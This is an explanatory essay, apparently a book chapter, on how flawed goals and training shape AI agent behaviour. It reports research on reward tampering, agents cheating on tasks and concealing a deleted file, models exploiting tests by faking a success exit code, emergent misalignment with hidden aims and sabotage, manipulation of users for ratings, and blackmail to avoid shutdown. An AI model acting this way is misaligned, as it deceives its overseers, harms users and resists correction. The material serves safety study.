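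A designer who expects heavy-tailed errors could tell the agent to choose the option with the highest score below 3. With 300 options, that choice has an expected value of about 0.7. If the errors are normally distributed, the same cap lowers the expected value from 2 to about 1.5. The cap makes much less difference for an agent that can compare only two or three options. The best instruction therefore depends on how the errors are distributed and how many options the agent can compare. Heavy-tailed noise did not harm the thermostat in the same way, because its controller used the mean of its belief and so discounted implausible readings, which an agent that maximises a raw score does not do.

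Developers of language models already limit the search in another way. They subtract a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this works when errors have light tails. The weaker the penalty, the more true value the best policy achieves, without limit. With heavy tails, some policies reach an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the original model. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.)

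A policy can raise its average score greatly while incurring little penalty. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t², the original model produces a reply with an error above a million once in a trillion replies. Suppose a new policy produces such replies once in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 1,000 or more, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02 nats, because 999 replies in 1,000 come from nearly the same distribution. Users would notice hardly any difference and no improvement. If the value and the error were both standard normal, the original model would produce a score of a million so rarely that the same change would result in a KL divergence of about 250 million nats.

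Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of reward models from 2024 and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which is reassuring for those models. But they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy tails, which are common in the real world.

### Do stronger agents cheat more?

These arguments suggest that the same flawed goal should become more dangerous as agents get stronger. An agent overoptimises when it pushes its score past the point where the true value begins to fall. Two 2022 studies of how this depends on the agent had different results. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models of different sizes against the same learned reward. The larger models gained less from the training but didn't overoptimise more. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt gave agents of varying capability misspecified rewards in several simulated environments.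 The more capable agents often scored higher on the stated reward and lower on the true one, and in some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because today's models are far more capable and can recognise and exploit loopholes in ways that the agents of 2022 couldn't. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often current agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

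| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios were the same for every model, so the nearly eightyfold range in cheating rates comes from differences between the agents. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available to the public, and both cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated less than its predecessor, although the margins of error are wide, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5.

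These results are consistent with the argument about tails and the sales example, which concern agents that maximise the stated score. A strong language model may instead have learned during training to do what the user evidently meant, and its ability helps it recognise that deleting another team's file doesn't count as success. Developers also train their models differently, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the difference comes from capability and how much from training. A fair test of Pan et al.'s finding would train weaker and stronger versions of one model in the same way, against the same flawed reward. The table does show that a task description can be good enough for one agent and badly inadequate for another, even when the more reliable agent is the stronger one.

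A model's cheating rate can also depend on whether it sees a teammate cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, although the same kind of agent rarely cheated when working alone. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated. A designer who has tested a task description on a single agent therefore can't assume it will work for a team of identical agents.

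Writing the missing conditions into the goal can reduce cheating overall but increase it in some models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The first set didn't mention cheating, the second told the model to solve the task legitimately, and the third, the strictest, listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0 per cent under the first set to 8.5 per cent under the third, but four models cheated more often when told not to. Some of the remaining cheating also changed form, as models searched less for published solutions and tried more often to probe the computers that ran the test. A team that changes models would therefore have to retest even a plain prohibition, because wording that reduced cheating in the old model might increase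 it in the new one.

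## Agents that influence the goal or the evidence for it

An agent that learns its goal from people may be able to change what they tell it. When the assistant in the earlier example asked which city its user was going to, the user had already chosen, so the assistant could only learn that choice. Suppose instead that the user hasn't decided, and the assistant earns a point for getting a ticket to whichever city the user chooses. If one city has plenty of trains and the other has hardly any, the assistant can raise its score by persuading the user to choose the city with more trains.

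A dual effect changes how much a controller learns, but not what it should expect to conclude. In the room that is equally likely to be at 18 or 20 degrees, a thermometer that is right four times in five moves the probability of 18 to either 0.8 or 0.2. One that is right 19 times in 20 moves it to 0.95 or 0.05. The average probability is 0.5 in both cases, so the thermostat can get a more accurate answer by choosing the second thermometer, but it can't bias the answer toward the more convenient temperature.

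### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this difference into a formal test for agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. A learning process is a rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each candidate reward function R, given the complete history h. Under a policy π, the expected learned reward function is

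Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h) · R

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over candidates. The process is *unriggable* if, at every point in the history, this average is the same for all policies the agent could follow from then on. It is *uninfluenceable* if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where μ ranges over the possible environments, which include everything settled before the agent acts. The history then matters only as evidence about μ. An assistance game has this property, because the human's goal is drawn before the first move.

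Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent's expected later belief about μ equals its present belief, just as the thermostat's did. Some unriggable processes can be influenced, however. In their main example, a child adopts the career recommended by the first parent it asks.

| What the child believes | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | The process is |
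|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on banker or doctor with equal probability | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents answer independently, they may disagree. The child's goal then depends on which parent it asks, so no fact about the parents determines it. But since the child can't predict the answers, it can't steer itself towards either career.

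Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can flip a switch that reverses the goal, so that it earns its reward by losing. The probability that its goal is "white wins" is one half whether or not it flips the switch, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program flips the switch.

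Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable process over a larger set of environments. This offers only limited reassurance, because the equivalent process may learn very odd goals. For the child with independent parents, one such process learns "1.5 times banker minus 0.5 times doctor" when both parents would say banker.

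A riggable process can make an agent choose an action that is worse under every candidate goal. Suppose a child learns which career to pursue by asking one parent, and the mother will say banker and the father doctor. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1, whichever parent the child asks, except that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both. A child who maximizes the reward under the learned goal will ask the mother and get 9 instead of 1, even though asking the father gives 1 more under either reward function.

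| Action | Score under the banker's reward | Score under the doctor's reward | Goal the child learns | Score the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 whichever career is right. But the child asks the mother, because it compares a reward of 9 for asking her, measured under one goal, with a reward of 1 for asking him, measured under the other. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some consistent relabelling of its candidate reward functions would make the best policy accept a loss that is guaranteed whichever reward function is right.

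They also trained agents on a small grid where each step subtracts 0.1 from the score and the agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask them. With its goal still half banker and half doctor, it went directly to the money, which scored 4.9 under that mixed goal but −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given it.

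Their remedy is to define the goal as what the agent *would have* learned under a fixed default policy, such as going straight to the mother. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now. It could write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by forging the message, because a forgery is no evidence of what the person would have written. On the grid, the agent using this remedy collected the stethoscope at once and scored 0.9.

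The remedy requires a lot of work in advance, because designers have to choose the default policy and define what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The team that specifies the goal can therefore leave the goal open but has to fix the rules for learning it before the agent starts.

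### Reward tampering and the paths that allow it

An agent may also interfere with the process that computes its reward, which is called reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses it with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Controlling a variable can help an agent earn reward only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's actions to its reward. Without such a path, the agent has no incentive to control the variable, though a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

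In their example, an agent pushes objects around a grid, and its designers want diamonds in a goal area. By mistake, the reward program starts out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. A user corrects the program if the agent passes by, and the agent can also flip the two settings itself by standing on certain squares. The intended path is for actions to affect reward through the state of the grid, but they can also affect it through the later reward program. A standard reinforcement learning agent uses both paths. It sets the program to reward rocks as well as diamonds and then collects everything.

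*Current-reward evaluation* removes the second path. If θₜ denotes the settings of the reward program at time t, a standard agent adds up R(sₜ; θₜ), the reward each future state will get from the program in place at that time. The modified agent, planning at time k, adds up R(sₜ; θₖ), so it judges every future state by the program it has now. It would then gain nothing by breaking into the computer that records its rewards, provided the current program scores events in the world.

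A longer path remains if the agent foresees that a new program would change its own later behaviour. Its actions affect the later program, which affects its later actions, which in turn affect the state of the grid. Because the agent still judges that state by its present program, it protects the program from change. On the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks, so the designers' mistake becomes permanent.

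Another version plans as if it would follow its present program forever, so it doesn't take the longer path either. It doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings, and it gathers diamonds once the user has corrected it. But this agent is indifferent to correction, so it won't seek out the user or protect the program from accidents. It may also spend an hour moving rocks into the goal area and the next hour moving them out again.

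Both versions require that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the program, for example, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

An agent that treats the user's instructions as evidence about a fixed, hidden goal can plan ahead for corrections. Under similar assumptions, its only reason to influence the instructions is to make them more informative. Everitt and colleagues note that this can still be dangerous, because an agent might interrogate its user by force. The agent also never observes the goal, so it can't check its model of the user against experience. If that model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction.

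An agent can also falsify the reward program's inputs without changing the program. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera. Designers can prevent this by applying the reward program to the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are instead of to the camera image. The agent knows it put the pictures there, so they don't change those beliefs. The program must then interpret the beliefs correctly, which may be difficult if they are the internal states of a neural network.

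### Approval for an action not taken

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, change the learning algorithm to avoid giving the agent an incentive to tamper with its feedback. At each step, a supervisor scores an action, taking its long-term consequences into account, and the agent learns to choose high-scoring actions without planning ahead. In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other. Training then adjusts the probability of the scored action.

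Suppose an agent can either do its task, which the supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0. Pressing the button adds 100 to the next score the agent receives, and the agent presses it 10 per cent of the time. If the agent receives scores for the actions it carries out, the task scores 1 and the button scores 100, so training favours the button. If it instead asks about an action drawn independently of the one it carries out, the button adds an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the score, whichever action it asks about. The task then averages 11 and the button 10, which preserves the true difference of 1.

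The general proof has the same structure. If d is the true score and c the corruption, the average update is

E[(d + c) · g] = E[d · g] + E[c] · E[g]

where g is the direction that makes the action in the question more likely. The last term splits into a product because c depends only on the action carried out. It is zero because g averages zero under the agent's own policy.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents gather apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and an agent can push the blocks.

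| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed. Most of the improvement came from training agents on approval without having them plan ahead. Agents trained that way didn't seek out the blocks, but they still tampered when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

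The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network already trained on the true rewards, so the tests don't show that people could give equally good approval. People may find it especially hard to judge actions that nobody carries out. The proof also fails if an action raises only the scores for questions about that action. Suppose the button adds 100 only when the agent asks about the button. Pressing the button then has an average score of 10, compared with 1 for the task, so training favours pressing it. Training favours the task only if the agent presses the button less than 1 per cent of the time.

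*MONA* (2025) develops the approval half of this approach. The agent maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. This removes the incentive for tricks that raise reward only after several steps, but not for tricks that work in one step, which should be easier to catch. The overseer does much of the planning, so the agent can pursue only long-term plans whose value the overseer recognises.

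### A cut that fails

A similar proposal for websites is meant to stop a recommender from changing users' opinions to get more clicks. The recommender chooses posts by predicting what users would click if their opinions stayed as they were at the start.

Suppose a user sees five links in turn and leaves after the first one they don't click. They click each cat link with probability 0.5. They click the first panda link with probability 0.4, but reading one panda post makes them click every later panda link. Five panda links bring 2 clicks on average, and five cat links bring 0.97. A recommender that assumes the user's opinions won't change predicts only 0.66 clicks for pandas, so it shows cats. This design removes the incentive to change opinions, but the recommender can still change them as a side effect. If the probability for the first panda link were 0.6, it would predict 1.38 clicks for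 pandas and show them, and the user's opinion would change.

The design can also leave the incentive in place. For example, a mobile game might use a program that chooses a strong opponent for each new player and earns money when players buy weapons. A sword and a mace are equally good, but the mace is flashier and costs more. Players who lose to a mace come to overrate it and buy one, while players who lose to a sword buy the cheaper sword. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designers have the program predict purchases from each player's original ranking of the weapons.

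However, players who lose to a mace also learn how to fight with one. In the program's data, the new skill and the new ranking always occur together, so the program can explain the purchases equally well by either. If it attributes the purchases to the skill, restoring the original ranking does not change its predictions, and it keeps choosing opponents with maces.

If opponents carried one of two swords instead, players would learn the same skill either way and the design would work. More data might also separate the two explanations, but players who learn to use a mace without coming to overrate it could be unusual, such as artists who buy weapons for their looks. Removing an arrow from a diagram is therefore not enough, because the agent also has to learn a correct model of a situation that may never occur.

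### When people's preferences change

All these designs assume that there is a right goal to protect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both requests are sincere, and knowing her mind perfectly at both times wouldn't settle which one the assistant should follow.

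In Carroll and colleagues' model, θₜ represents everything about a person at time t that affects how they judge an action, and the agent's actions can change it. An engineer can add θₜ to the state and predict how it will develop, but the specification is still incomplete because this doesn't determine which θ to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by the standards of every θ the person could come to have.

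Suppose an assistant can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. With his original views, he rates each exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a believer, who rates further exposure at +100, and he returns to his original views whenever the assistant leaves him alone. He rates being left alone at 0 under both views. Ten exposures in a row are worth −1,000 by his original standards, +1,000 by his final standards, and +800 if he judges each one by the views he holds just before it. The table shows what eight possible objectives imply if Bob starts with his original views.

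| Whose preferences score each step | What happens to Bob | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at that moment | The assistant makes him a believer | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The assistant makes him a believer | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | The assistant leaves him alone | Had he started as a believer, it would keep him one |
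| Those the person would have had without the AI | The assistant leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve on their natural development |
| The person's at that moment, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | The assistant leaves him alone | May forbid almost everything |
| The person's now, with no planning ahead | The assistant leaves him alone | A less capable agent, which may still offer clickbait |
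| One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to make and defend that choice |
| All those the person could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | The assistant leaves him alone | Inaction is often the only option |

Leaving Bob alone looks right, but that judgment doesn't follow from the numbers. The same numbers would apply to influencing a patient who disliked exercise at first and later valued it, which many people would welcome.

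Scoring by people's initial preferences can push them away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't solve the problem either. Exposing Bob benefits the agent only from the third round, so an agent with a short horizon won't do it. But clickbait gets clicks now and loses trust later, so only an agent with a longer horizon avoids it.

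Existing training methods already use some of these objectives, usually implicitly. Carroll and colleagues compare Leike and colleagues' two-phase plan to scoring by initial preferences. They compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to scoring by final preferences, since people judge a reply after it has influenced them. They conclude that designers have to choose between excessive caution and difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts the second option. It treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and holds that designers should also control how preferences change. This approach makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to decide which changes are good.

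The same problem arises for whole societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system's recommendations can contaminate the data that later systems learn from, so even regular retraining may bring back preferences that earlier systems helped to create.

### Models trained on their users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel given the weather. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded this. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly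 with almost everyone else.

Adding safety examples to the training hardly reduced the harm, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what such feedback can teach a model but doesn't measure how often real people give it.

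In 2025, OpenAI reported that its April update to ChatGPT had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have helped make the model sycophantic. The update included several other changes, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a controlled test at Meta, where users gave a heart to about one in a thousand of the chatbot's messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, live users gave 9.7 per cent more hearts than they gave a model trained without the hearts reward. With a weight of 0.3 on hearts, they gave 28 per cent more. The helpfulness and safety scores fell at both weights, and helpfulness fell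 further at the higher one.

Before this training, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual heart rates of ten earlier chatbots. The training led users to send more hearts, as intended, but hearts became a worse sign of a useful answer. Users often send one to end a conversation warmly, and under strong optimisation the chatbot began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which can prompt a heart whether or not the answer helped.

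*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at users' ratings of whole conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations flagged as potentially disempowering, meaning that they might weaken a user's judgement or control, received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Training on such ratings could therefore reward disempowering behaviour. The data don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply, and neither this study nor Meta's test measured whether the AI had changed what people wanted.

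Designers could look for such changes by following users for longer. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) replaces the single predicted reaction with predictions of several kinds of user behaviour over different periods. If a model starts to gain one kind of reaction while losing others, its designers can identify that reaction and penalise it. They still have to decide which of a user's later reactions to trust, because they must choose whether each behaviour counts for or against the model.

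## How the stated goal shapes what training produces

Even if designers have chosen a reward that the agent can't influence, training compares only the behaviours the agent tries in the situations it meets. Policies that behave alike in those situations earn the same score, however much they differ elsewhere, so something other than the reward must determine which of them training produces.

### Four thermostats with the same score

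Suppose the thermostat that learned from winter data can sense only whether the room is cold or warm and whether it is dark or light outside. The reward is exactly right, because the thermostat receives it for heating a cold room and for leaving a warm one alone. But in the training data, the room is cold whenever it is dark and warm whenever it is light, so two of the four combinations never occur.

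| Learned rule | Cold and dark (in training) | Warm and light (in training) | Warm and dark (new) | Cold and light (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat when it is cold | On | Off | Off | On |
| Heat when it is dark | On | Off | On | Off |
| Heat only when it is both | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Heat when it is either | On | Off | On | On |

All four rules get a perfect score in training, though the household wants only the first. Another year of the same data wouldn't distinguish them. If training left 20 yes-or-no decisions untested, 2²⁰ policies, or about a million, would share the top score.

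A few summer nights in the data would eliminate two of the four rules, and a few cold, bright days would eliminate another. Without such data, the rule that training produces depends on the learning algorithm and the initial network. Both make some rules easier to learn than others, and researchers call these tendencies inductive biases.

### The coin at the end of the level

The first experimental demonstrations came from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, where a character starts at the left of a level and dodges monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully,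 but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a different goal. The reward was exactly what the designers meant, so the specification was not at fault. An agent that got stuck in the new levels would instead have a capability failure. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing a goal than if it is following a fixed habit. In a small grid world, their test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that walked reliably to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when it started from a new square.

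A success rate alone can hide an agent's failure to pursue the stated goal. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it, yet it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, since a character crossing the level often runs into the coin by accident. The trained agent's small advantage may have come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

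Langosco and colleagues also found that one reward had produced two different goals in a single agent. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

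In another game, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, although nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape. A third agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so almost every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest. The sales agent put the means in place of the end because its designer specified the wrong reward, but this agent learned the same mistake from a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the real goal or brings reward more often.

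Small changes to the training data can have large effects. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. An agent that ignores coins still hits roughly half of the randomly placed ones, so it would miss only about 1 per cent of the available reward in this training set. That difference in reward between the two goals was enough to change the agent's behaviour. Because the difference is so small, a policy within 1 per cent of the best training score might have either goal.

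Some tasks need more varied training data than others. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication of CoinRun, an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where the target was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

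### From insecure code to general malice

The game-playing agents were small networks trained from scratch. A large language model has already learned a lot from human writing before anyone trains it to behave in a particular way, so it has many more ways to generalise from a lesson. The best-known example is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it.

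The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of selected questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none, and fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the study, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model with downloadable weights.

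In one comparison, only the requests differed. The user explained that the insecure code was for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The assistant's answers contained the same security holes, but the model trained on them did not become broadly misaligned. What the model learned from the code therefore depended on the reason given for requesting it.

A common explanation is that a language model can imitate many characters, and that fine-tuning changes the weight of each. In a toy model, a malicious character has a weight of 0.001 and a well-meaning one has a weight of 0.999. When nobody has asked for a security hole, the malicious character adds one in half of its answers, and the well-meaning one does so by accident in one answer in a hundred. By Bayes' rule, each flawed example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50. After two examples, the odds are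 2,500 to 999, which gives it a weight of about 0.71. If the user asks for the hole, both characters supply it equally often, so the examples don't change the weights.

Training a network is not the same as applying Bayes' rule, and GPT-4o gave bad answers to a fifth of the questions rather than nearly all of them. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalise so broadly. The effect appears consistently across model families, sizes and training methods, even when researchers adjust a model only through a single rank-1 adapter. For a 5,000 by 5,000 grid of weights, that means adjusting 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

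Narrow fine-tuning on subjects other than code can also cause broad misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned narrowly on medicine, sports or finance, using 168 prompts from outside those fields and eight answers to each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time, the sports model 27.3 per cent and the finance model 34.5 per cent.

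*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset to see whether a slightly different training run would learn the narrow lesson without the broad one. It found no strong examples of runs that fitted the data about as well and were better aligned elsewhere. The starting model seems to matter more than the schedule. Its internal activations in response to a test question, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. Training different starting models on the same data may therefore have different side effects.

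### The same reward with a different instruction

Betley and colleagues wrote bad examples on purpose, but faults in training can also arise in ordinary work, as when a model can pass tests without doing the task. Anthropic studied this fault in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to exploit such tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. One exploit is to end the program early with the exit code that signals success, so that the checking program records a pass although the tests never ran.

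The model learned to exploit the tests, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, its scores worsened on evaluations of quite different misbehaviour that nobody had rewarded. When asked simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When it worked on software for detecting this kind of exploit, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

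Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts then made the model behave well in chats, but it stayed misaligned in tasks where it acted by itself using software tools. The thermostat has the same problem, since training on chats doesn't specify how the model should behave when nobody is talking to it.

The researchers then repeated the training after adding one line to the model's instructions that presented exploiting the tests as acceptable. The tests and rewards stayed the same, and the model still exploited the tests more than 99 per cent of the time. But its misalignment on the other evaluations was 75 to 90 per cent lower. The technique is now called *inoculation prompting*. The toy model of two characters suggests that it works because breaking a rule is a sign of bad character only if the rule applies.

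This result matters for separate design because two training runs with the same reward function produced one agent much more dangerous than the other. Both agents exploited the tests almost every time, so they earned nearly the same reward. In the LQG problem, every competent engineer given the same cost weights and the same model of the house will calculate the same control gain. But a team that trains a language model to score well on a given reward function can end up with agents of very different character, depending on a sentence that has no effect on the score.

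The added line did not repair the specification. A customer who needs working code is no better off because the model had permission to skip the tests. The result also differs from Kouremetis's finding that instructions change how often finished models cheat. Those models were given the instructions during the test, whereas this model was given the instruction during training and behaved differently later without it.

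### Better behaviour from a flawed reward

Inoculation prompting leaves the exploit in place and limits what else the model learns from it. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and colleagues try to stop the model from learning the exploit at all, still without correcting the reward. The model first produces answers under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour. It is then trained on those answers as if they had been given under an instruction that permits misbehaviour.

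Suppose a flawed reward gives 1 to both honest solutions and exploits, and the model exploits the tests in 5 per cent of attempts when told not to, 30 per cent when told nothing and 60 per cent when told that it may. Ordinary training, with neither instruction, would reinforce 30 exploits in every hundred attempts. Recontextualization generates the attempts under the instruction not to exploit, then trains on them as responses to the instruction that allows it. This reinforces 95 honest solutions and only 5 exploits, whereas the model would have produced only 40 honest solutions under the permissive instruction. The model therefore learns to solve tasks honestly even when told that it may exploit the tests.

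Azarbal and colleagues report that the method prevented models from learning to favour evaluation scores over the quality of their replies, write code that handles only the faulty tests, lie to users or become sycophantic. But a model that learns to disregard one kind of permission may also learn to disregard others that its users meant seriously.

The same mismatch between instructions can do harm. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Alexander Turner asked a model for solutions with an instruction that encouraged exploits. They removed every solution that contained an exploit and trained the model on the rest without the instruction. Every remaining example had an honest outcome and would have earned full reward from a check on outcomes alone, yet the trained model exploited tests more often than before. The written reasoning in those examples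 discussed exploits more than usual, and the model apparently learned from that reasoning as well as from the outcomes.

### Examples and reasons

Reasons can also work in the designers' favour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. It concludes that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of chats without tools, so it gave the model little guidance in tasks with tools. The model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about AIs that misbehave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

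The researchers then tried several ways to close the gap and measured the results on three fictional temptations: to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. The sizes are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training data | Size | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with answers that resist the temptation | About 30 million | 15% |
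| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

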